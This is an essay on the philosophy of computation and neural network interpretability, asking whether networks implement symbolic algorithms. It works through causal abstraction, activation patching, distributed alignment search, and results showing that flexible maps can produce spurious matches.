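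### Symbols built from smaller operations

Among the systems that combine structured representations with subsymbolic computation, Chalmers includes a framework that Steven Piantadosi published in 2021. Its basic operations are two rules from mathematical logic, called S and K, for rewriting strings of symbols:

- Kxy becomes x, so K keeps the first of two items.
- Sxyz becomes xz(yz), so S applies x to z, and applies the result to whatever y gives for z.

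Logicians can build other concepts from these rules. In one standard encoding, "true" is K and "false" is SK, because K picks the first of two items and SK picks the second. We can then write "p and q" as p, followed by q, followed by "false". If p is true, this picks q, and if p is false, it picks "false". For "false and true", the rewriting goes like this:

| Step | Expression | What it represents |
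|---|---|---|
| Start | SKK(SK) | "False and true" |
| 1 | K(SK)(K(SK)) | No change |
| 2 | SK | "False" |

K on its own encodes "true", but it also occurs inside "false" and throughout the intermediate expression, so it does not always mean "true". Chalmers can therefore say that the basic computational items are below the level of representation. Yet the rewriting also implements a symbolic algorithm. It always gives the right truth value, and it takes smaller steps than a procedure that works directly on "true" and "false". For "(false and true) and true", the rewriting takes four steps and the procedure takes two.

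So a system whose smallest steps are subsymbolic, in Chalmers's 2023 sense, may still implement a symbolic algorithm at a higher level. Chalmers can accept this, because he claims only that the most interesting subsymbolic algorithms, mainly neural networks in his examples, do not implement symbolic ones. But he cannot reach this conclusion just from the fact that networks compute below the level of representation. He also needs the evidence about their behaviour and steps.

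### The defence of symbolic computation

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum answered Chalmers and other critics in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* (2023). They mainly argue that combining representations is itself a form of computation. At least four of their six properties concern how representations combine, so they think evidence for these properties is also evidence for computation over a language of thought. They add that this holds even if a subsymbolic system carries out the computation and does other things as well.

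They also cite experiments on how people use such representations from moment to moment. People who hold several objects in visual memory can lose an object's features one at a time, or swap features between objects, including fairly abstract features such as whether a book is open or closed. If memory stored each object as a single blend, we would expect its features to fade together. This is reasonable evidence that human memory keeps features separate, but it doesn't show that trained networks do.

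Quilty-Dunn and colleagues are right that combining representations is a computation, but their reply does not establish the computational version as Chalmers defines it. His network for passive sentences also computes over structured representations, since its output depends on who loves whom, yet it has no units that stand for single words. The classical version adds that all cognitive computation uses the language of thought, whereas Quilty-Dunn and colleagues explicitly allow other formats in the mind. They therefore disagree with Chalmers less than it first appears. Chalmers writes that if they are defending only the representational version, his one objection is that they are not ambitious enough.

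In another commentary, *Properties of LoTs*, McGrath, Russin and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways the six properties could relate to a language of thought. The properties may be signs of a language of thought, in which case some underlying mechanism has to explain why they occur together, or they may be what a language of thought consists of. The paper's subtitle compares these possibilities to a bear's footprints and the bear itself. McGrath and colleagues argue that which possibility is correct determines whether deep networks are alternatives to a language of thought or potential implementations of one.

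Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that they don't know whether the six properties are all there is to a language of thought, though their working hypothesis is that the properties are signs of something deeper. If so, a network might have all six and still lack the mechanism that produces them in minds. If the properties are all there is, they say, deep networks could implement a language of thought without any mechanism that looks especially symbolic. To implement one in this sense, a network only needs to have the six properties. Its steps don't have to match those of a symbolic algorithm, so it could implement a language of thought even if Chalmers is right.

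### Algorithms in part of a network

A language model might use column addition for sums and something quite different for poems. The model as a whole would not implement column addition, because that algorithm has no output for a request for a poem. But we can make a narrower claim by considering only prompts that ask for sums, or by treating some of the model's units as a smaller network whose inputs are the activations it receives from the rest. The definition of implementation allows both, as long as we say which we are doing.

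Such a part would not contradict Chalmers, who grants that networks may have operations resembling symbolic ones. He gives these little weight because they are a tiny subset of the operations a network could perform on its representations. But that comparison is with all possible operations, not with the ones the network actually performs. Grammatical English sentences are a tiny subset of the possible strings of letters, yet they make up most of what English speakers write. A network could likewise mostly use the few operations that respect symbolic structure, particularly if its training rewarded answers that depend on that structure.

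Researchers need experiments to determine how much of a network's computation such parts perform, because outputs alone cannot show this. To learn whether a model uses column addition, for example, they have to find the units that might represent the carry, change their activations, and see whether the tens digit of the answer changes as it would in column addition.

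## Testing a network against an algorithm by intervention

In column addition, 32 + 45 produces no carry, so the answer is 77. If someone wrote in a carry of 1 after a pupil had added the ones column, the pupil would get 87. Likewise, if a network uses column addition, changing the activations that represent the carry from their state for 0 to their state for 1 should change its answer from 77 to 87. The theory of causal abstraction extends this test to other algorithms and networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the theory to define implementation.

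### Intervening and then mapping

The theory describes both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. In column addition, the variables are the digits and the carries. In a network, they are the activations of the units, and the weights and activation functions determine the rules. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, and the rest of the computation continues as usual.

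To compare the network with the algorithm, we assign a group of network variables to each variable of the algorithm and specify how to read that variable's value from the group's state. The groups cannot overlap, and some network variables may belong to no group. Together, these readings make up an abstraction map α, which also matches interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. For example, setting a group to a state that α maps to a carry of 1 corresponds to setting the algorithm's carry to 1.

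Write N for the network, A for the algorithm, i for an intervention on the network and ω(i) for the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that has a counterpart,

α(Run(N with i)) = Run(A with ω(i))

where "Run" gives the values of all variables once the computation has finished. In words, intervening on the network and then mapping the result gives the same values as mapping the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. Choosing an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so the condition also covers ordinary runs.

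Causal models record which variables depend on which, but not the order in which a machine computes them, so a network that adds both columns at once can pass this test.

### What ordinary runs can miss

Geiger, Harding and Icard's main example is a task that psychologists have given to people and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain the same thing twice or both contain two different things. Two apples and two cups are alike, and so are an apple with a pear and a cup with a spoon. Two apples and a cup with a spoon are not alike. People and chimpanzees can learn the task, and some researchers have argued that it requires symbols.

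The natural symbolic algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair is the same or different, and B₂ does this for the second pair. The algorithm answers "alike" if B₁ and B₂ have the same value.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a circuit that uses other variables. D₁ records whether the first pair is the same or different. D₂ is the answer to the whole task, which the circuit works out directly from all four objects and copies to its output. We can read B₁ from D₁ and work out B₂ from D₁ and D₂. For example, if the first pair is the same and the answer is "not alike", the second pair must be different.

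If the circuit computes D₁, then D₂, then its output, each of its steps matches a step of the algorithm, so it meets the earlier conditions for implementation on runs without interventions. But suppose the objects are two apples, a cup and a spoon, and we change D₁ from "same" to "different". The circuit still answers "not alike", because its output doesn't depend on D₁. If we make the same change to B₁ in the algorithm, both pairs count as different and the answer becomes "alike". The intervention shows that the circuit calculates B₁ without using it, which no ordinary run could have shown.

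### A network that passes

Geiger, Harding and Icard also build a small network that does use the two variables. Its four inputs x₁ to x₄ are numbers that stand for the objects. Its units apply ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer has two units for each pair. For the first pair, they compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the objects are the same, both units are 0, and otherwise exactly one of them is positive. Their sum is the size of the difference, a = |x₁ − x₂|. The other two units do the same for b = |x₃ − x₄|. The rest of the network computes

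ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

and an output of 0 means "alike". Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two weights as +0.99, but this must be a misprint. With a plus sign, two pairs that both differ by 1 would give 1.98, which means "not alike". The formula for the original version of the example, in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, has the minus sign.

The table shows three ordinary runs, followed by an intervention on the third:

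| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Before the last ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Alike |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Alike |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| 0, 0, with the units for 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Alike |

In the last row, we use the third run's inputs but replace the activations of the first pair's two units with their activations from the second run. This corresponds to changing B₁ from "same" to "different". Both pairs now count as different, so the algorithm's answer changes to "alike", and so does the network's.

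The map assigns B₁ the value "same" if the first pair's two units have equal activations. This works for every state an input can produce, but not for every state we could impose. Suppose both pairs are the same and we set both of the first pair's units to 1. The map still assigns "same", so the output should be "alike". But the rest of the network receives a = 2 and b = 0, and outputs 0.02, which means "not alike". No input can make both units positive, so we can leave such states out of the map. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that, for neural networks, it may be more natural to consider only interventions that set values the model actually produces.

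The verdict also depends on which inputs we allow. Suppose both pairs differ, but b is smaller than a. The expression before the last ReLU is then a − b − 0.99a − 0.99b, or 0.01a − 1.99b. This is positive whenever b is less than a/199, which is about 0.5% of a. For the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 0.004), the network outputs about 0.002 and so answers "not alike", although both pairs differ. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 would reduce the threshold to about 0.05% but not remove it. With a weight of exactly 1, the expression would never be positive, so the network would always answer "alike".

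So the network implements the algorithm for inputs of 0 and 1, but not for arbitrary real numbers, where it doesn't have the right input-output behaviour. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid the problem in their version by using only three shapes, each with a fixed numerical code. This gives 81 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to check every case. They checked all ordinary runs and all swaps of one or both variables, including 531,441 combinations in which each variable took its value from a different input, and found no mismatch.

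### Swapping activations between inputs

The intervention in the table is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. We run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, replace some of the activations in the base run with those from the source run, and let the base run continue. We then swap the corresponding variable in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy.

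Swaps are convenient because we don't need to know in advance which activations mean "same". As *PLOT* (2026) points out, a swap specifies an intervention, not a map from the network's states to the algorithm's values. We can construct the map afterwards by giving each state the value the algorithm's variable has on the input that produced it. If two inputs put the units in the same state but give the variable different values, no such map exists, and the algorithm is not a causal abstraction of the network for that choice of units.

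A circuit can score 50% for a variable that has no effect on its output. The circuit that ignores D₁ gets every ordinary input right. If the values are only 0s and 1s, there are 16 possible inputs and 256 combinations of base and source. In half of these, the two values in the first pair match in both the base and the source, or differ in both, so the swap should not change the answer. The swap never changes this circuit's answer, so the circuit is right in that half and scores 50%.

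According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables means that every possible swap has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. But a large network has too many inputs to test every swap, so researchers use a sample. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) accordingly defines both causal abstraction and the score relative to a chosen set of input pairs, which means that a score of 100% doesn't cover pairs outside that set.

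### Why trained networks need a translation

In the network above, each intermediate variable has its own units. Training usually produces distributed representations instead, in which copying one unit's activation copies partial information about several variables.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units mix them by rotating the point (x₁, x₂) through 20 degrees:

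- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The algorithm simply stores p and q and then combines them. Suppose the base is "false, true" and the source is "true, true". Swapping p should make the answer true:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: false, true | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
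| Source: true, true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base with p from the source, after rotating back | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Copying h₁ fails because p also affects h₂. For the last row, we first undo the rotation, which gives two coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. We then copy the first coordinate from the source, reapply the rotation and run the rest of the network. The network is the same throughout, and only our description of its hidden layer has changed.

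A reversible redescription like this is called a translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of some translation of the system. They call this relation abstraction under translation and think it captures the idea, defended by Chalmers and others, that implementing a computation means mirroring its causal structure. Strictly, the relation holds between two causal models, so it suits the question of whether one algorithm implements another. To apply it to a brain, one first has to describe the brain as a causal model.

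The definition leaves open which translations we may use, and the choice can change whether a circuit counts as implementing an algorithm. The circuit that ignores D₁ passes if we may redescribe D₁ and D₂ as B₁ and B₂. But to set B₁ to "different", we then have to set D₁ to "different" and also rewire D₂ so that it reports whether the second pair is different. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that this circuit implements the algorithm, and they think we are reluctant to agree because the algorithm doesn't explain the circuit's behaviour well. One could also conclude that the definition is too permissive, especially since nearly every network would implement nearly every algorithm if there were no limits on translations. For trained networks, researchers mostly allow only linear translations such as rotations.

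### Searching for the rotation

The "p and q" network has only two hidden units, and we know how it mixes its inputs. For a trained network, researchers have to find the rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search. The researchers first choose a layer and decide how many coordinates each variable gets. The search then repeats these steps for many pairs of inputs:

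1. Swap a variable in the algorithm between a base and a source, and record the output.
2. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the layer's activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back and let the network finish.
3. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's.

The search changes only the rotation and keeps the network's weights fixed. Earlier methods tested one group of units after another, which takes too long in a large network and misses variables that share units. But because the search for a rotation uses the algorithm's outputs as its target, it might find one that produces them by chance, so its scores need checks that an ordinary measurement wouldn't.

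Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to small networks that they had trained to decide whether two pairs are alike. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the networks gave the right answer even for objects that they had not met in training. The table gives the best score in the first hidden layer for three algorithms that all solve the task:

| Intermediate variables | Best score |
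|---|---|
| Whether each pair is the same | 1.00 |
| Whether the first pair is the same | 0.99 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 |

For the algorithm with both variables, the best score without a rotation was 0.73, so the rotation made a large difference. In the next two layers, this algorithm scored at most 0.67 and 0.53 even with a rotation. We would expect this if the network had begun to combine the two relations into an answer by then. The high score for the second algorithm doesn't count against the first, because the second is the first with one variable left out.

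Geiger, Wu and colleagues concluded that the network implements a symbolic algorithm. The evidence is strong, though they computed the scores on the same data they used to find the rotations, and they report the best of three attempts. When they ran the search on networks with random weights, it could not raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. The trained networks had only 16 or 32 units in a layer, so a perfect score is unlikely to be due to chance. The network is therefore a good candidate for one that learned to implement a symbolic algorithm, but it is much too small to be one of Chalmers's "most interesting" networks.

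Their second experiment shows that even a perfect score can mislead. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi". The algorithm has a variable for whether the first word implies the second, and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. The algorithm scored 1.00 in one layer. But the part of the layer that seemed to represent the relation between the words split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. Copying both words in a swap has the same effect as copying the relation, because the words determine the relation. The network may therefore have worked out the relation only later. When they used the same method to look for the first object inside the other network's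 representation of "same", the score was no better than chance, which suggests that this network had already worked out the relation.

### A price comparison in a language model

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that others had trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes if a price lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. It answered correctly 85% of the time, even though they had restricted the distance between the limits to a range it could handle.

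They compared four algorithms that solve the task perfectly. To search a layer with 4,096 dimensions, they extended the method so that it also learned how many coordinates each variable needs. The baseline in the table is roughly the score for a random rotation:

| Intermediate variables | Best score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
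| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits, as a single item | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two algorithms score far higher than the other two, particularly relative to their baselines. The first is the second with one variable left out, so the two are again compatible. The low scores for the other two algorithms are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because Wu and colleagues looked for the variables only from the first digit of the price onwards. The limits come earlier in the prompt, and the model might have represented them together there.

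Wu and colleagues also tested whether the rotations worked under new conditions. A rotation found using limits of 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.95 with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. Rotations for the algorithm with two variables still scored 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". In a randomly initialised model of the same size, the search reached 69%, about what one would get by always giving the most common answer, and the score fell to 0% under new conditions. So Alpaca probably does check the price against each limit, although the evidence covers only one simple task in a small model from 2023.

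### Combining algorithms

If no single algorithm scores well, the network may be using different ones for different inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. An algorithm for this task could add the first two numbers and then the third, start with another pair, or add all three at once. They tested whether each layer represented the separate numbers, the sum of a pair or the complete sum.

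Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers had its own representation. By layer 11, only the complete sum fitted. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sum of any other pair, probably because the model reads from left to right, but neither this sum nor any separate number fitted all the inputs. The hypothesis that a layer already held the complete sum scored 100% everywhere, even where the numbers were still separate. This score is trivial for the same reason as BERT's perfect score. If a swap copies everything that affects the answer, the network gives the source's answer, whether or not it has done the addition yet.

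Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined several algorithms into one that uses different intermediate variables for different inputs. For some inputs it may use none, specifying only the answer and not the steps. An algorithm that specifies the steps for fewer inputs has fewer chances to be wrong but also explains less. They found that, at every level of accuracy, combined algorithms could explain more inputs than single ones, both in this task and in one about logic.

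A combined algorithm of this kind can still be symbolic, since it could be a program that checks the input and then chooses a method. Researchers could therefore use one to show that a network implements a symbolic algorithm even after every simple candidate has failed. But the rule for choosing the method is part of the algorithm, and if that rule has to list the inputs one by one, the result is closer to a lookup table than to an explanation. A good test is whether the rule picks the right method for inputs that the researchers did not use to construct it.

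### What a score below 100% means

Strict implementation requires every swap to match, so a single mismatch shows that the algorithm is not a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen map and translation. The mismatch doesn't show that the network fails to implement the algorithm, because another translation might work, as one did in the "p and q" example. A search may also miss the best rotation, or the network may represent a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate. Wu and colleagues note that failing to find an algorithm with their method does not prove that the network lacks it.

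Even a variable that the network ignores can score 0.50, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that the network implements 90% of the algorithm. The score is also an average, so it can be high even if the algorithm always fails on some group of inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat a score above some cutoff as approximate abstraction, which is the approximate implementation discussed earlier, and say that the right measure depends on the purpose. For safety, for example, one may need a perfect match on some inputs and care less about others.

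Some of the mismatches come from errors in the network's ordinary answers. Alpaca gets 15% of the price questions wrong, while all four algorithms get every one right. Its input-output behaviour therefore differs from theirs, so on Chalmers's definition it implements none of them. Wu and colleagues write that Alpaca implements a simple algorithm, but this is only approximately true. An algorithm that made the same mistakes as the model could in principle score 100%. For example, if a language model guesses carries by looking only one digit ahead, an algorithm with that rule should match it better than column addition does.

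But the algorithm that fits a network best may not be the best explanation of what it does. Suppose a network treats one pair of different objects as the same and otherwise follows the same-or-different algorithm. Strictly, it implements only a version of the algorithm that makes an exception for this pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that the simpler version may still be the better explanation, for instance if it better predicts how the network handles new inputs, or if the larger system tends to correct the network's answer for this pair. The simpler version also lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair as the same, whereas under the version with the exception, the network's answer is correct.

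## Whether every network implements every algorithm

Researchers mostly use simple rules, such as rotations, to match a network's states to an algorithm's, but the definition of implementation doesn't require the rule to be simple. If any rule is allowed, a network may implement every algorithm that gives the same answers as the network, and there would be little point in asking whether it implements a symbolic one. Philosophers first raised this worry about ordinary physical objects.

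### Programs in walls and coffee cups

Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states. In 1992 the philosopher John Searle argued that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules had the same structure as the program.

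A cup of coffee can "compute" 3 × 4 by repeated addition in this way. Suppose the coffee cools from 80 to 60 degrees, and we match its temperatures to the running total:

| Temperature | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Each time the coffee cools by five degrees, the total goes up by 3, and the total ends at the right answer. Putnam generalised this by assuming that an object never returns to exactly the same physical state. We can then match its successive states to those of any automaton, in whatever order the automaton goes through them.

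Chalmers answered that, besides matching the states of a single run, the object must be one that would have gone through the right states if it had started differently. The coffee fails this test because nothing we could do to it corresponds to asking for 2 × 5.

But Chalmers also saw that this requirement is too weak on its own, because an object can meet it without adding anything. Suppose an object has a dial, which we can set to "3 × 4" or "2 × 5", and a clock that counts steps. We match the first setting at step 2 to a total of 6, and the second setting at step 2 to a total of 4. If we had set the dial differently, the object would have gone through the right totals for that setting, but only because whoever wrote the matching rule had done the additions.

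Chalmers therefore required the states to have several components. For repeated addition, these might be the tens digit of the total, its ones digit and the number of additions left. Each component must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the algorithm specifies, whatever combination of values they have. Ten components with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and an ordinary object is very unlikely to behave correctly in all of them by accident. The clock and dial fail this requirement because no part of them holds the ones digit, so we can't change only that digit.

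The philosopher Frances Egan criticised this account for suiting Chalmers's metaphysics better than it suits cognitive science. Chalmers wanted to show that the right causal structure is enough for a mind. Egan holds that computational explanations in cognitive science often work by identifying the mathematical function a mechanism computes, as Marr did for early vision, and a description of causal structure can leave that function out. Her criticism doesn't support the claim that a coffee cup implements every algorithm, and the dispute about networks concerns the steps they carry out as well as the functions they compute. But she is right that an account of implementation has to suit some purpose, and the choice of purpose matters for networks too.

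### A theorem about networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that separate components don't solve the problem if we may use any translation of a network's activations that works on one layer at a time. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. We could list the possible inputs one after another, as we can with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
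3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with something left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

If these hold, some translation makes every swap of activations between inputs have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

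The proof constructs the translation layer by layer. It first chooses new coordinates for a layer so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. This is possible because a coordinate can be any real number, and there are far more real numbers than inputs on the list. We can therefore read the value of any variable from any coordinate. For example, if a coordinate identifies the input as 36 + 59, the carry is 1.

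Suppose we copy this coordinate into a run on 32 + 45. One coordinate now identifies the input as 36 + 59 and the rest identify it as 32 + 45. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations it stands for. Column addition with a carry of 1 would give 87, so we pick activations from which the network will output 87. They might be very close to the ones that 42 + 45 produces. The third assumption ensures that suitable activations exist, and there are enough of them for every mixture because small changes in activations don't change the output.

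The network passes the test because of how we constructed the translation, not because it uses a carry. To construct it, we had to use column addition to work out that the answer should be 87. Like the dial in the earlier example, each coordinate records the whole problem and leaves the calculation to us. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts excludes the original clock and dial, but it doesn't exclude a system in which every part contains its own dial.

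The theorem covers "any algorithm" only in a limited sense, because its fifth assumption requires the algorithm to give the same outputs as the network. A network that gets some sums wrong therefore doesn't implement column addition. But the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the rule for each variable can be. An algorithm could compute the carry and then look up the answer in an enormous table that contains all the network's mistakes, and the network would implement that algorithm.

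The second assumption also excludes some networks from the theorem, such as the small network that compares pairs, whose first hidden layer gives the same activations to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet this assumption, provided their activations are exact real numbers. Real computers round, so a layer has only finitely many states, but the proof needs infinitely many unused ones. This gap probably matters little in practice, because experiments on real computers found translations of the kind the theorem describes.

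### How easily the translations can be found

In these experiments, Sutter and colleagues searched for a translation with each of three kinds of map. The simplest could only select units, the second could also rotate the layer, and the third was a reversible neural network, so it could bend and stretch the activations in complicated ways.

They used a network that was right more than 99% of the time when deciding whether two pairs were alike. With rotations, the score for the algorithm that compares each pair separately fell sharply by the third layer, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With the non-linear map, the score was close to perfect in every layer. The fall may be evidence that the network combines the two comparisons as it goes along, but only if we have a reason to prefer rotations to the non-linear map.

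They then tried the search on networks with random weights, which haven't learned to do anything. For the same algorithm, the most complex map scored over 80%. The results were more extreme for Pythia, a family of language models, on a task about names. For example, after a sentence about Juana and Kristi, "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or second person is the giver. The non-linear map scored 100% on untrained models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

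The largest of these models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task. The non-linear map could still match them to the algorithm, though with lower scores than before they were trained.

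On Chalmers's definition, the untrained models don't implement the algorithm, whatever their score, because they give wrong answers when nobody intervenes. The theorem doesn't cover them either. But their scores show that a flexible map can learn the task and use the network only to store the input and produce the output, so a perfect score with such a map is not evidence that a network implements an algorithm.

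Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the experiments differently, writing that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to identify the required interventions and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This is true of only one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. Its score stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. For the other algorithms, they report that the maps were so easy to learn that even untrained networks scored highly.

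A more important failure occurred on the name task, where the map scored low on names that were not used to find it. It had apparently learned what to do with particular names rather than how to detect who was giving something to whom.

### Spurious matches with linear maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps, like more complicated ones, can produce false matches. They do this by connecting two unrelated directions in a layer, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output.

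They begin with an imaginary language model that knows English grammar. We add one unit, which records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. We can put numbers on this. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let the model write "are" if n is above 0 and "is" otherwise. Now redescribe g and n by their sum and difference, which amounts to rotating them by 45 degrees and changing the scale:

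| Run | g | n | g + n | n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| The man, with g + n from the woman | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

In the last row, we copy only g + n and then calculate g and n from the two new coordinates. The swap turns a difference in g into a change in n, which makes the verb plural. The model therefore appears to follow a rule that women take plural verbs, even though it doesn't use g.

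Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a match a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one whenever the two directions exist and the activations are separated enough along them. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. They also found a map in Pythia, a real model with about a billion parameters, that made the subject's gender control the verb's number.

That rule is implausible, and an ordinary run refutes it, since the model writes "is" after "the woman". The second example is more worrying because the model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, ordinarily gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. In the *MIB* benchmark, rotations alone could not locate a carry in this model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. They could then change the carry in 27 + 64, for example, and turn the answer from 91 into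 81.

To test this apparent evidence for column addition, they varied the two coordinates and recorded the answers. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. When they ran the same test on a real rule of grammar, that plural subjects take plural verbs, the two directions could coincide. They could also link the supposed carry to changes in the answer of amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not cause.

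They then removed the two coordinates, and the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with about 99.1% when they removed two random coordinates. A carry occurs for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, so a model that depended on these coordinates for the carry should have made far more mistakes. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't add with the carry that the search found, but it isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may still represent a carry in some other way, perhaps non-linearly.

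### Restricting the maps

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, or only rotations. This gives sensible results on Pythia, where the score for rotations rose roughly as the model learned the task. The restriction also fits how networks work. Units compute weighted sums, so later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract. If a map needs eight layers of its own to extract a variable, the rest of the network may have no way to extract it.

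This reason doesn't show that networks store everything linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of a pattern gives the symbol and its size gives the position. If we allowed only linear maps, we would wrongly conclude that such a network has no separate variables for these symbols. They knew of no similar case in a pretrained large language model, but that might be partly because most researchers search with linear maps.

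Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding from the Pythia results that the model stores this variable linearly, though they are tempted to. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. When there is no independent reason to expect linear representations, they recommend weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had earlier tried to do this for probes, small models that read information from a network's activations, but never agreed on how to balance the two.

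A practical check is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the score is just as high, it isn't evidence of anything training produced. This check rejects the perfect scores on the name task, but it might not reject the false carry in Llama, because that match uses a direction that changes the answers to sums, and an untrained model can't do sums. For such cases we also have to remove the supposed variable and test whether the network can still do the task.

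### Requiring the parts to represent something

Another response is that a network implements an algorithm only if its parts represent what the algorithm's variables represent. The coffee cup then does not implement the algorithm, because 70 degrees does not represent the number six. Fodor's slogan for this view was "no computation without representation". Chalmers rejected the view for physical implementation, which he wanted to define without mentioning meaning.

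For this to help, we need to know what a network's parts represent before we decide which algorithm it implements. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions from earlier work by Harding. A part represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part could misrepresent the property. In the theorem's construction, every coordinate identifies the whole input, so every coordinate meets the first condition for the carry, and that condition excludes nothing. The second condition excludes the imaginary gender unit, which the model never uses, and probably the false carry in Llama.

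But a condition about use is causal, and we could have added it to the definition without mentioning representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think that the content of intermediate parts comes largely from their causal role. If so, we need to know which algorithm a network implements before we can tell what its parts represent, so we can't use what they represent to decide which algorithm it implements. Someone could avoid this circle by basing content on the network's training or its designers' purpose. That would exclude untrained networks, but training on correct sums gives a network the purpose of adding, not of carrying.

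### Separating implementation from explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept the weak notion of implementation here, as they did with the circuit that ignores D₁, because the translation still gives us complete control over the network. They would ask separately whether the algorithm explains the network's behavior. A good explanation should predict how the network will behave in new situations, including after further training.

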